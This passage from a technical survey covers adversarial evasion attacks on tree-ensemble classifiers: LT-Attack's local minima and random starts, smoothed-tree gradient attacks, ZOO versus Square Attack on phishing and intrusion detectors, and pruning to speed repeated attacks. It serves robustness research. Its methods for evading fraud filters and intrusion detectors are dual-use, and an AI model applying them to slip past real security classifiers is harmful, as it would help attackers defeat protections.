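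If the starting example's class has a higher total than x0's class, the model cannot predict x0's class, so the search always returns a valid adversarial example. The model may assign that example to a third class with a higher total than both, so an attacker who wants one particular class has to check for this.

Restricting the search to two classes can also make it miss smaller perturbations. Suppose x0 is a 4 and the starting example is a 7. The search may reach a tuple that the model classifies as a 9 but in which the total for 7 is lower than the total for 4. This tuple is adversarial, but it is rejected under the two-class score. The minimal perturbation for the full model is the smallest over all nine wrong digits, so a search that starts from a 7 can find the smallest perturbation for 4 versus 7 and still miss a closer 9. The full attack starts from several random examples, which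 makes it more likely that at least one search targets the digit with the smallest perturbation.

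## Local minima and starting points in leaf tuple search

LT-Attack's result can depend on its starting point. On the example ensemble, it reaches the optimum from (9, 1), but from (1, 9) it stops at an L∞ distance of 4, twice the minimum.

The input (1, 9) reaches PSU, which scores +3. The point in its box nearest to x0 = (2, 2) is just past (2, 6), and the only bound tree is tree 2, whose leaf S requires b > 6. Changing S to R gives PRU, which is closer but scores −1, so the search rejects it and stops.

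The optimum, QRU, differs from PSU in trees 1 and 2. Changing S to R lowers the attacker's score by 4 and changing P to Q raises it by 3, so both changes together leave a score of +2. But the search can make only one change at a time, and neither works alone. Changing only S to R gives PRU, which puts the input back in x0's class. Changing only P to Q gives QSU, which is still 4 away under L∞ and further away than PSU under L1 and L2. PSU is therefore a local minimum under all three distances. The convergence theorem does not rule out QRU, because leaf Q appears in none of the closer neighbours.

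PSU is the only adversarial box where the search gets stuck. It reaches QRU in one move from QSU or QRV, and in two from QSV.

### Random starts and a binary search

Zhang and colleagues run the search from 20 random starts and keep the result closest to x0. To create each start, the attack adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to every feature of x0, redrawing the noise until the model puts the result in a different class. The features run from 0 to 1, so many starts lie far outside the data. A binary search along the line between the start and x0 then finds a point where the class changes, and the leaf tuple search begins just on the adversarial side of that point.

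The binary search moves the starting point closer to x0, but it can also move it into a worse box. The input (5, 10) lies in QSU, from which the leaf tuple search would find the optimum. The line from there to x0 drops below a = 4 while b is still above 7, so it enters PSU and stays adversarial until b reaches 6. The binary search therefore ends near (3.5, 6), and the leaf tuple search gets stuck at a distance of 4.

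If the standard deviation equals the features' full range, which is 10 in the example ensemble, about 56% of draws are adversarial. Of these, 36% lie in PSU before the binary search and 43% after it. The 57% outside PSU after the search lead to the optimum, so the chance that all 20 starts miss it is about one in 20 million.

### Nudges after convergence

When the search stops, the attack tries to escape a local minimum by slightly changing the adversarial example it found. Each trial changes each feature with probability 0.1 to a nearby value drawn from a Gaussian. If one of 300 trials gives a closer adversarial example, the search continues from there.

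To escape from (2, 6) in the example ensemble, a trial has to raise a by more than 2 and lower b. About three trials in 300 change both features in any direction.

The nudges appear to help a great deal on images. On MNIST, the attack without them reached an average L2 distance of 0.108 and took 0.105 seconds per input, while the full attack reached 0.072 and took 0.243 seconds. On Fashion-MNIST, the distance was 0.096 without the nudges and 0.073 with the full attack. If both versions used the same number of starts, the nudges account for the whole improvement.

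*Iterated Local Search*, by Lourenço, Martin and Stützle, explains why the size of such a step matters. After a very small step, the search usually falls back into the same local minimum, while a very large step has the same effect as a new random start. When each feature changes with a fixed probability of 0.1, the size of the step depends on the dataset. On the breast-cancer data, which has 10 features, 35% of trials change nothing, while on MNIST a trial changes 78 pixels on average.

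### How many trees separate the answers from the optimum

Zhang and colleagues turned the nudges off and counted the trees in which LT-Attack's answer and the exact solver's use different leaves. The ijcnn dataset has two classes and 22 features.

| Dataset | Trees | Differing trees after the binary search (median) | Differing trees after the leaf tuple search (median) | Estimated neighbourhood size needed (median) | Estimated neighbourhood size needed (maximum) |
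|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| ijcnn | 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Web spam | 100 | 56 | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| Forest cover types | 160 | 23 | 9 | 6 | 65 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 62 | 23 | 8 | 121 |
| MNIST, all digits | 400 | 115 | 33 | 7 | 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 400 | 174 | 56 | 10 | 18 |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 490 | 172 | 36 | 64 |

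On the larger models, the leaf tuple search removes more than half of the differences from the exact answer that remain after the binary search. But its typical answer still differs in 23 of 300 trees on HIGGS and 172 of 1,000 on MNIST 2s and 6s.

A large number of differing trees does not necessarily mean a much larger distance. Two tuples can be equally far from x0, as PSU and QSU are under L∞, and the exact solver returns only one of the tuples at the minimum distance. On HIGGS, LT-Attack's distances are close to the minimum on average despite the 23 differing trees.

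The last two columns estimate how many trees the search would have to change in one move to get from its answer to the exact one. The estimate works as follows:

1. List the trees in which the two answers differ and shuffle the list.
2. Pick a tree whose new leaf raises the attacker's score, and switch it to the exact answer's leaf.
3. Keep switching trees from the list until the tuple is valid, adversarial and closer to x0 than it was before the move. These switches count as one move.
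4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every tree matches the exact answer, and record the size of the largest move.
5. Do this for 200 shuffles and keep the smallest result.

From PSU in the example ensemble, step 2 switches tree 1 to Q. This gives QSU, which is no closer, so step 3 also switches tree 2 to R and reaches QRU. The estimate is 2, which is correct here. (The pseudocode printed in the paper never resets its count between moves, so it would always return the total number of differing trees. The published numbers fit the description above.)

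The estimate can be too high because the procedure tries only 200 orders, while 23 differing trees have about 2.6 × 10²² possible orders. The procedure also uses only leaves from the two answers, although a path through other leaves might need smaller moves. The estimate can also be too low, because the real search always takes the closest adversarial neighbour and so may leave the path the procedure found and get stuck somewhere else.

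Zhang and colleagues conclude that about three more moves, each changing up to eight trees, would probably reach the optimum for half of the HIGGS inputs. Three is the fewest moves that could change 23 trees, so some inputs would need more. An exhaustive search of that neighbourhood is infeasible because there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose eight trees out of 300, before choosing their leaves.

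### Up to 1,000 starts per victim

Pigmans measured how much the starting points matter, using the same nine boosted models and the first 100 test inputs for each. One experiment varied the number of random starts from 2 to 100 (2 to 50 for the three image models) and repeated every setting 50 times. More starts gave a smaller average distance on every dataset. The improvement leveled off only on the breast-cancer data, because the attack had reached the optimum there.

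Another experiment ran 1,000 starts per victim under L∞ and compared each answer with the exact solver's. A start counted as a success if its distance was within 0.0001 of the minimum. Dividing 1,000 by the number of successes gives the average number of starts per success for that victim.

For most victims in the breast-cancer data, the search reached the optimum from every start. About 16 were harder, but none needed more than 50 starts on average. The ijcnn victims split fairly evenly between easy ones and ones that needed more than 1,000 starts. For most MNIST victims, the search never reached the optimum in 1,000 starts. Every dataset had some victims for which every start succeeded.

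Starting points that miss the optimum miss it by different amounts. For one MNIST victim, the best and worst answers differed by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for ijcnn the largest difference was about 0.4.

The MNIST result fits a pattern that Lourenço and colleagues describe in large optimisation problems. As a problem grows, the local minima found from random starts cluster more tightly at a fixed percentage above the optimum. Better solutions still exist, but a random start becomes less likely to find one. This is their main argument for searching near a good answer, as the nudges do, instead of restarting at random.

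### Other ways to choose the starts

Pigmans also tried to improve on the standard random starts, with little success. On the victims that every setting could attack, reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.2 gave worse results, and values of 0.6 and 0.8 made almost no difference. The average distance on the breast-cancer and MNIST data was lower at 0.2, but only because the attack found no adversarial start for the victims furthest from the other class, which left them out of the average. On the breast-cancer data, this excluded 10% of victims and lowered the average by about 15%.

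The example ensemble has the same trade-off. Reducing the standard deviation from 10 to 2 raises the share of adversarial starts that lead to the optimum from 57% to about 72%, because a closer start is more likely to land in a closer box. But it also reduces the share of draws that are adversarial from 56% to 7%.

Another variant drew every change from a distribution with two narrow peaks, one on each side of the victim's value. On ijcnn, peaks 0.5 to 0.7 away from that value beat the standard starts on the first 100 victims. They did worse than the standard starts on the next 100, so the gain probably came from fitting the distance to the first 100 victims.

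Starting points in fixed directions did even worse on most datasets. Pigmans attacked each victim from two starts, one with 1 added to every feature and one with 1 subtracted, and used smaller steps where those failed. On ijcnn this was clearly worse than two random starts, and on MNIST it only matched the worst random runs. On the breast-cancer data it did about as well as 20 random starts, but the advantage disappeared when Pigmans reversed the direction of three features.

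On the breast-cancer data, trying every combination of directions took 1,024 starts and did worse than 50 random starts. On the diabetes data, 256 such starts roughly matched 50 random ones. One likely reason is that the directional starts change every feature by a similar amount, while a random start leaves some features almost unchanged.

The most promising variant started each attack from the five nearest starts that had succeeded on earlier victims of the same class. On the first 100 victims this was no better than five random starts, and on the breast-cancer data it was much worse, missing the optimum for 15 of the 16 hard victims. Pigmans then built up a larger stock of starts by attacking 100 other victims first. With that stock, the attack missed the optimum for only one breast-cancer victim, and its five starts did about as well as 50 random ones. The larger stock helped slightly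 on ijcnn but not on MNIST, where results got worse for about as many victims as they improved.

### Sharing starts between easy and hard victims

Suppose each start independently reaches the optimum with probability p. All n starts miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| p | Average starts needed | Success within 20 starts | Success within 50 starts | Starts for a 95% chance |
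|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 88% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 50 | 33% | 64% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 10% | 22% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 2,995 |

Pigmans expects 50 starts to solve every victim that needs fewer than 50 on average. By this formula, a victim that needs close to 50 on average has only a 64% chance of being solved in 50 starts. Victims with no success in 1,000 starts may also need far fewer than 1,000 on average. If the chance of success per start, p, is 0.3%, a victim needs about 333 starts on average, but there is still a 5% chance that all 1,000 fail.

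The formula also helps explain why the averages kept improving slowly up to 100 starts. Each start reduces a single victim's chance of failure by the same factor. But if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across victims, the average chance of failure after n starts is 1/(n + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many starts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the same explanation for language models that try a problem repeatedly, which is that a few very hard problems dominate the average.

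Giving every victim the same number of starts wastes effort. Suppose two victims share 40 starts, and each start has a 50% chance of success on the easy victim and a 2% chance on the hard one. With 20 starts each, the attack is almost certain to succeed on the easy victim and has a 33% chance on the hard one. With 6 starts for the easy victim and 34 for the hard one, the chances are 98% and 50%.

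If each start succeeds independently with probability p, one more start after the first n adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the chance of success. This gain is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), so the twentieth start helps most on a victim that needs 20 starts on average. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) derives a nearly identical rule for sampling from language models. Extra starts therefore help most on fairly easy victims when the budget is small, and on hard victims when it is large.

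Pigmans suggests concentrating on the hard victims. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, do the opposite for neural networks and progressively drop the images that look hardest to attack. They aim to fool as many images as possible within a fixed number of steps, so they avoid using steps on images that they will probably never fool. Dropping hard victims makes less sense when the aim is a small average distance, because extra starts can find a closer adversarial example even if they don't reach the optimum.

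The attacker does not know p, the probability that a single start reaches the optimum, and cannot easily estimate it. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) shifts effort towards harder questions as it goes, but it relies on a score that shows whether an answer is correct. LT-Attack has no such score, because the attacker cannot tell an adversarial example at a local minimum from one at the optimum. If the first few starts all give the same distance, the victim may be easy, or the starts may have reached the same local minimum. With p = 2%, the first five starts all miss the optimum 90% of the time.

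A verifier can sometimes show that an attack has found the closest adversarial example. On the example ensemble, Chen and colleagues' simple method gives a lower bound of 2, so an attacker who has found an adversarial example at distance 2 can stop. An attacker stuck at 4 has a reason to try another start.

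## Gradient attacks on a smoothed copy of the trees

LT-Attack doesn't use gradients because a tree ensemble's score is flat between thresholds. In *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022) instead build a smoothed copy of the ensemble, follow the copy's gradient, and use the resulting input against the real model. They call this the smoothed tree attack (STA).

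### Replacing thresholds with probabilities

In the copy, an input passes each test with some probability. For the test "is feature j above v?", the probability of a yes is

q = sigmoid((xⱼ − v) / (τσⱼ)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here σⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j in the training data, which puts features with different units on a common scale. The temperature τ controls how gradually q rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold. At the threshold, q is always ½.

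An input therefore reaches every leaf with some probability, which is the product of the probabilities along the leaf's path:

P(leaf) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_D,

with 1 − q in place of q wherever the path takes the "no" branch. Each tree outputs the average of its leaf values, weighted by these probabilities. The copy's score is the sum over the trees, and it has a gradient everywhere.

Tree 1 of the example ensemble gives +1 if a > 4 and −2 otherwise. With σ set to 1 for simplicity, its smoothed output is −2 + 3q, and the gradient of that output with respect to a is 3q(1 − q)/τ. At a = 2, where the real tree outputs −2, the temperature τ has the following effect.

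| Temperature | Probability of leaf Q | Smoothed output | Gradient in a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 0.27 | −1.19 | 0.295 |
| 1 | 0.12 | −1.64 | 0.315 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | −1.95 | 0.106 |
| 0.2 | 0.00005 | −2.00 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000002 | −2.00 | 0.00000006 |

At a low temperature, the smoothed copy matches the real tree almost exactly but has almost no gradient. Raising the temperature too far makes the copy inaccurate and also shrinks its gradient, because the output changes so gradually.

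For the whole ensemble at x0 = (2, 2) and temperature 1, the gradient is 0.33 in a and 0.66 in b. It points towards raising both features, as the optimum in QRU requires, whereas Kantchelian and colleagues' coordinate descent changes only b from the same starting point. At temperature 0.5, the gradient in b is six times the gradient in a, and at 0.2 it is almost 150 times as large. This is because the gradient at lower temperatures comes almost entirely from the nearest threshold, and b = 3 is 1 away while a = 4 is 2 away.

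### Checking the result on the real trees

Suppose an attacker follows the gradient of the copy at temperature 1 from x0 in very small steps. The copy's score becomes positive near (3.3, 4.3), but that point lies in PRU, where the real score is −1. An attack that checked only the copy would stop there and return an input that the real model still assigns to the original class. The real class changes only when a passes 4, near (4, 5.4).

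That point is in QRU, but its L∞ distance from x0 is 3.4 because the gradient kept raising b well past 3. Lowering b to just above 3 would keep the same leaf tuple and give the optimal distance of 2, but STA does not include this step.

Castiglione and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.052 on German credit applicants, 0.105 on Adult Salary (predicting income) and 0.026 on breast-cancer data. The attack was usually weaker at 0.001, where the copy is nearly as flat as the real model. On the credit data it was also weak at a temperature of 1, because inputs that fooled the copy often did not fool the real trees. An attacker therefore has to tune the temperature for each dataset.

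The best temperatures are low. At 0.05, a threshold one standard deviation from the input adds almost nothing to the gradient, so the attack depends on much closer thresholds. Each forest in these experiments has 100 trees of depth 4, with up to 1,500 tests in total, so there are probably some thresholds near many of the inputs.

### Sampling one path per tree

Computing the exact gradient means visiting every node of every tree, which is up to 2^D − 1 tests in a tree of depth D. STA has a cheaper version that follows a single path in each tree. It relies on the identity ∇P = P ∇log P. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the gradient of one smoothed tree is

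Σ over leaves of P(leaf) × [leaf value × Σ over tests on its path of ∇log q],

again with 1 − q for the "no" branches. This is an average of the bracketed quantity, weighted by the probability of each leaf. The attacker can estimate it by walking down the tree once, choosing each branch at random with the copy's probabilities, and computing the bracket for the leaf at the end. The walk passes only D tests.

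In tree 1, at a = 2 and temperature 1, a walk reaches Q 12% of the time and gives an estimate of 1 × 0.881 = 0.881. Otherwise it reaches P and gives −2 × −0.119 = 0.238. The average is 0.12 × 0.881 + 0.88 × 0.238 ≈ 0.315, which is the exact gradient.

A single estimate can be far from this average, but Castiglione and colleagues found that one path per tree was enough. They suggest that the errors largely cancel when an ensemble has many trees. The errors grow much larger at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.2, only about one walk in 22,000 reaches Q and gives an estimate of 5, while the others give 0.00045.

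### The search

STA starts at x0 and repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the copy's prediction error. To help the search escape flat areas, each step also multiplies one randomly chosen feature by a random factor close to 1. The noise is proportional to the feature's value, so it has no effect on a feature whose value is 0.

The search limits how far each feature can move, measured in percentiles of the training data. With a budget of 0.2, a median income can move anywhere between the 30th and 70th percentiles. With a budget of 0.5, it can move to any income in the data. These are large changes, and STA looks for any adversarial example within the budget, not necessarily the nearest one.

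### Results against black-box attacks

Castiglione and colleagues tested random forests and XGBoost, a widely used boosting program. They compared STA with random changes and with two black-box attacks, GenAttack and NES. GenAttack is a genetic algorithm, and NES estimates a gradient from the model's outputs at random points around the input. The table shows the accuracy remaining at a budget of 0.2, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

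| Model and data | No attack | STA, all paths | STA, sampled | GenAttack | NES | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, German credit | 71.9% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 42.9% | 45.6% | 70.5% |
| Forest, Adult Salary | 77.6% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 7.2% | 43.7% |
| Forest, breast cancer | 95.4% | 7.4% | 9.0% | 8.1% | 10.6% | 89.9% |
| XGBoost, German credit | 75.3% | 42.3% | 42.3% | 25.4% | 41.5% | 72.9% |
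| XGBoost, Adult Salary | 85.3% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 44.7% |
| XGBoost, breast cancer | 96.0% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 84.5% |

Assuming that inputs the model already misclassified stayed misclassified, the all-paths version fooled 38% to 99% of the correctly classified inputs. The sampled version did almost as well. But on XGBoost with the credit data, GenAttack reduced accuracy to 17 percentage points below its level under STA, so STA missed many adversarial examples within the budget. In a separate test, adding the random noise lowered accuracy under STA in the same setting from 42.5% to 36.3%, still well above the 25.4% under GenAttack.

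STA's main advantage over GenAttack is speed. On the credit and cancer data, both versions of STA took about 0.3 seconds, NES took 1.3 to 1.7 seconds, and GenAttack took 19 to 139 seconds. On Adult Salary with a random forest, STA took 3.2 seconds with all paths and 0.37 seconds with sampling, NES took 4.2 seconds, and GenAttack took 1,084 seconds. The paper does not state how many inputs each of these times covers.

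The all-paths version is at most about five times faster than NES in the times Castiglione and colleagues report, although they write that it is more than ten times faster. Only the sampled version reaches a factor of ten, and only on Adult Salary.

The STA paper includes no results from an exact solver, which it describes as too slow for large tests, and no comparison with LT-Attack. STA's optimality ratio is therefore unknown.

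### Smoothed trees for counterfactual explanations

Lucic and Haned (2019), in *FOCUS*, had already used the same kind of smoothing to find counterfactual explanations, and their method does try to keep the change small. At each step it minimises

[copy's probability of the original class, if the real model still predicts that class] + β × distance from x0.

The search checks the condition on the real trees at every step. Once their prediction changes, the first term becomes zero and only the distance remains, so the search moves back towards x0. On the example ensemble, this would reverse much of the unnecessary increase in b.

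The check matters because the least accurate copies agreed with the real model on only about 70% of predictions. FOCUS still found a valid answer for every input in all 42 experiments, although Lucic and Haned chose its settings partly to ensure this.

The FOCUS paper also compares its method with Feature Tweak, an older heuristic that moves the input to a suitable leaf of one tree. FOCUS had a significantly smaller average distance in 20 of 36 comparisons and a significantly larger one in 8. It did worst on single decision trees, where its average L2 distance was 11% to 19% larger than Feature Tweak's on three of four datasets. Feature Tweak's answers on single trees are valid, so on those three datasets FOCUS's average distance was larger than the minimum by at least the same percentages.

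FOCUS also beat DACE, a method based on integer programming, in five of six comparisons. But DACE minimises a different quantity that also penalises unusual inputs, so this result does not show that FOCUS beat an exact solver. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada describe FOCUS as slow and often unable to find a valid answer on larger models, but they do not include it in their main comparison.

### Estimating a gradient from the real model

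An attacker without a smoothed copy can try to estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly and observing how the model's output changes, as the black-box attack ZOO does. If none of the feature changes crosses a split threshold, the estimated gradient is zero.

Rajhans and Khawarev, in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (July 2026), measured how misleading the results can be. They attacked classifiers for phishing pages and network intrusions with ZOO and with Square Attack. Square Attack makes random changes within the budget and keeps those that increase the model's error, so it needs no gradient and can cross a threshold in one jump.

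They summarised each result with a robustness index, the average accuracy under attack over all L∞ budgets from 0 to ε_max:

index = (1/ε_max) ∫ accuracy(ε) dε.

The largest budget was 0.3 standard deviations per feature. A model whose accuracy stayed at 98% throughout would have an index of 0.98, while one whose accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 0% would have an index of 0.5.

| Data | XGBoost, no attack | XGBoost, ZOO | XGBoost, Square | Forest, ZOO | Forest, Square |
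|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.915 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.679 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.654 | 0.492 |

On the phishing data, ZOO made XGBoost look almost fully robust, while Square Attack brought the index down to 0.36. ZOO did worse even though it made 980 queries per input at each budget and Square Attack made 150. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not help on this dataset. Across five random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks on XGBoost was 0.53 to 0.58 on every dataset.

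Rajhans and Khawarev attribute ZOO's better results on random forests to smoother decision boundaries. But a forest's score, like XGBoost's, is flat between thresholds. Their forests for the phishing and UNSW-NB15 data had trees up to 12 levels deep, compared with 6 for XGBoost, so a small change to the input may simply have been more likely to cross a threshold.

Testing with ZOO alone can make a helpful defence seem to reduce robustness. When Rajhans and Khawarev retrained the phishing model on examples from Square Attack, the model's index rose from 0.37 to 0.76 under that attack but fell from 0.98 to 0.93 under ZOO.

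An attacker can still estimate a useful gradient from the real model by testing points further away. NES averages over random changes, which smooths the score much as a warm copy does, and it nearly matched STA in Castiglione and colleagues' experiments. ZOO therefore fails because it tests changes too small to cross a threshold.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) warned that trees might seem more robust than neural networks because they lack a gradient. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) nevertheless adds boosted trees to an intrusion detector, partly because gradient attacks get little information from them. The lack of a gradient offers little protection against Square Attack or LT-Attack, which don't use one.

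A high score can also reflect real robustness. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, attacked intrusion detectors with a black-box search and with a search that tries values on both sides of nearby thresholds. At a budget of 0.2 standard deviations on log-scaled features, a random forest and XGBoost still detected about 99.7% of attacks. An exact solver then proved that at least 99.8% of the tested attacks could not evade either model within the budget. Zaro let the attacker change only 42 of the 82 features and suggests that the trees may rely heavily on the other 40.

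## Reusing solved attacks across many inputs

A single attack measures a model's robustness at one input. Testing the whole model takes thousands of attacks, and so does adversarial training. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained their models on adversarial copies equal in number to a quarter of the training set. Some real attackers would also need many attacks, such as a scammer who registers many domain names and needs each one to pass a registry's fraud filter.

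The exact solver is usually too slow to run on every input in a large set. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) reports average solving times from about 10 seconds to more than 2,500 seconds per input on most of its models. At those speeds, 100,000 inputs would take between 11 days and almost eight years.

Apart from Pigmans' reuse of starting points, the attacks described so far solve each input from scratch. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, by Cascioli, Devos, Kuželka and Davis (2024), instead reuses a list of the features that earlier attacks changed. The researchers ran the exact solver on 10,000 inputs each from MNIST and a web-spam dataset. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. They attribute this to unusually sensitive parts of the ensemble, where crossing a few thresholds changes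 the score a lot for many different inputs.

### Pruning the trees

The method counts how often each feature changed in the adversarial examples found so far. It then lets the attack change only the features that changed most often and fixes the rest at the victim's values. A test on a fixed feature always has the same result, so the attacker can replace the test with the branch the victim takes. Any attack can then run on the smaller trees. The attacker has to prune again for each victim because the fixed values differ, but the list of features stays the same.

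Suppose only a may change in the example ensemble, so b stays at 2. Tree 2 tests only b, so it shrinks to the single leaf R. Tree 3 loses the test b ≤ 3 and leaf U. Five of the seven leaves and three of the eight valid leaf tuples (PRT, QRT and QRV) remain.

With an L∞ budget of 3, a can rise to at most 5, which rules out leaf V as well. The highest remaining score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, at QRT, so the pruned search finds no adversarial example. The full model does have one at a distance of 2, just past (4, 3), but reaching it requires changing b too. Cascioli and colleagues call this a false negative. Keeping only b would also fail at this budget, because b would have to rise by 4 to flip the class on its own.

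The opposite error cannot happen: any adversarial example x found on the pruned trees also fools the full model. To see why, run x down a full tree:

- At a test on a fixed feature, x has the same value as x0, so it takes the branch that pruning kept.
- At any other test on its path, the pruned tree has the same test, so x takes the same branch in both trees.

So x reaches the same leaf in the full tree as in the pruned one. Adding up the trees gives

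score_full(x) = score_pruned(x),

and the same holds for x0. The pruned model puts x and x0 in different classes, so the full model does too. The distance is also unchanged, because pruning alters the trees and not the inputs. The same argument works in reverse for any adversarial example that changes only the kept features, so a complete search of the pruned trees can miss only examples that change at least one fixed feature.

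### Choosing how many features to keep

Keeping fewer features makes the trees smaller and the search faster, but it also causes more false negatives. Cascioli and colleagues choose the number of features as follows:

1. Attack 100 inputs on the full model and rank the features by how often they changed.
2. Keep the top 5% of features and attack another 100 inputs on the pruned trees. Wherever that fails, attack the full model to see whether an adversarial example exists.
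3. If there are too many false negatives, update the ranking and repeat step 2 with 10%, then 20%, then 30% of the features.
4. If 30% is still not enough, keep 40% without a further test.

They stop at 40% because searching the full model is faster beyond that point.

The statistical test decides how many false negatives are too many. The aim is 90% confidence that the true false negative rate is below 25%. Suppose the pruned search would give a false negative on K of N inputs. The chance of seeing exactly k of them in a random batch of n = 100 is

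C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n inputs out of N. This is the hypergeometric distribution. A subset of features passes if the number of false negatives is so low that it would be unlikely at a true rate of 25%.

Four tests give a bad subset four chances to pass by luck, so the allowed 10% error must be split among them, 2.5% each. If N is large and the true rate of false negatives is 25%, the chance of seeing 16 or fewer in 100 inputs is about 2.1%, and the chance of 17 or fewer is about 3.8%. A subset therefore passes only if it has at most 16 false negatives.

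The guarantee applies to the false negative rate across all inputs, including those with no adversarial example within the budget, so the share of successful attacks lost can be higher. Pruned searches that run out of time don't count as false negatives. If all four tests fail, the 40% subset has no guarantee, but this happened in only 17 of 300 runs.

A stricter limit reduces the speedup. On miniboone, a particle-physics dataset, the mixed mode described below ran 6.3 times as fast as the full search with a limit of 25%, but 3.7 times as fast with a limit of 5%.

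### Falling back to the full model

The method has two modes. In pruned mode, the attacker accepts the false negatives. In mixed mode, the attacker tries the pruned trees under a short time limit and, if that finds nothing, runs the original attack on the full model. Mixed mode therefore finds an adversarial example whenever the original attack would.

If the pruned search takes 1/s of the full search's time and a share q of inputs falls back, the overall speedup is roughly

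1 / (1/s + q).

Cascioli and colleagues report averages of s = 9 and q = 10.5%, which would give a speedup of 4.6, but they measured an average speedup of 4. The formula assumes that the inputs that fall back take as long as the others, but they are often harder.

### Veritas

Cascioli and colleagues sped up two attacks, one of which is Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP for finding the smallest L∞ distance. Pruning removes the MILP's variables for the deleted tests and leaves. In the example where only *a* is free, this cuts the test variables from four to two and the leaf variables from seven to five.

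The other is Veritas, the search by Devos and colleagues. It looks for the input with the most favourable score within a fixed budget, instead of the nearest adversarial example. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that checking whether a perturbation of a given size is enough can be much easier than finding the smallest one that is.

Veritas builds on a graph from Chen and colleagues, in which each leaf is a node and a line joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Chen and colleagues merge groups of trees and list every compatible combination of leaves in each group, which soon uses too much memory. Veritas adds one leaf at a time and works on the most promising partial tuple first. Each partial tuple s has a priority

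f(s) = g(s) + h(s).

Here g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. For each remaining tree, h(s) adds the highest value among the leaves compatible with those choices and the budget. It never underestimates what the remaining trees can add, because any leaf the search later chooses is among those considered for its tree's maximum. It can overestimate, because the best leaves of two remaining trees may not overlap.

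At each step, Veritas takes the partial tuple with the highest f, picks a tree that still has several possible leaves, and creates a new partial tuple for each of those leaves. On the full example ensemble with a budget of 3, both features can reach at most 5, so R is the only possible leaf of tree 2.

| Step | Leaves chosen | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | R | −1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | +2 |
| Choose a leaf of tree 1 | Q, R | 0 | 2 | +2 |
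| | P, R | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Choose a leaf of tree 3 | Q, R, U | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| | Q, R, T | −1 | 0 | −1 |

QRU is complete and has the highest f, so no other tuple within the budget can score higher, and the search never has to explore P. On the trees pruned to feature a, R and T are fixed at the start and f is −2 + 1 = −1. This immediately proves that the pruned trees have no adversarial example within the budget.

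Veritas returns the nearest adversarial example here only because the budget rules out the alternatives. Without a budget, it would return QSU or QSV, which both score +6 but lie at distances of 4 and 5.

### Stopping Veritas early

On a large model, Veritas may run out of time before it completes the best tuple. The highest f among the unexplored partial tuples is still an upper bound on the score. If this bound is negative for a victim in the negative class, no adversarial example exists within the budget.

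To find an actual input quickly, Devos and colleagues also run the search with f(s) = g(s) + εh(s), where ε is between 0 and 1. A smaller ε favours partial tuples that are closer to complete. Each completed tuple gives a valid input, and its score is a lower bound on the best possible score. The search then raises ε and continues.

When leaf values are negative, the best score can exceed the score found divided by ε, which Devos and colleagues state is its upper limit. Suppose one tree gives −10 if a ≤ 4 and +1 otherwise, and another gives +16 if a ≤ 4 and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.2, the search compares −10 + 0.2 × 16 = −6.8 with 1 + 0 = 1 and returns the input that scores 1. The stated limit is 1/0.2 = 5, but the best score is −10 + 16 = 6. The upper bound from the unweighted search still holds when leaf values are negative.

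Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, describe another way to speed up the search. The search considers all partial tuples whose f is within ε of the highest and uses a second rule to choose which to expand, such as picking the one with the most leaves chosen. The answer's score is then at most ε below the best. They also adapt Veritas to targeted attacks, in which one particular class must outscore every other class at once. The usual approach compares two classes at a time, and they found that it gave wrong results in 7% to 30% of cases.

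The MILP solver can also stop early, but this saves little time. In Devos and colleagues' experiments, the solver took 114 hours in total, and stopping each run once its upper and lower bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes.

### Speedups

Cascioli and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with 33 to 784 features, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, HIGGS and web spam, all reduced to two classes. They attacked 10,000 inputs per dataset on XGBoost models, ordinary random forests and GROOT forests, which are random forests trained to resist attacks. The models had 50 trees, except for the forests attacked with the MILP, which had 25 because the solver was so slow. The table gives averages over the ten datasets.

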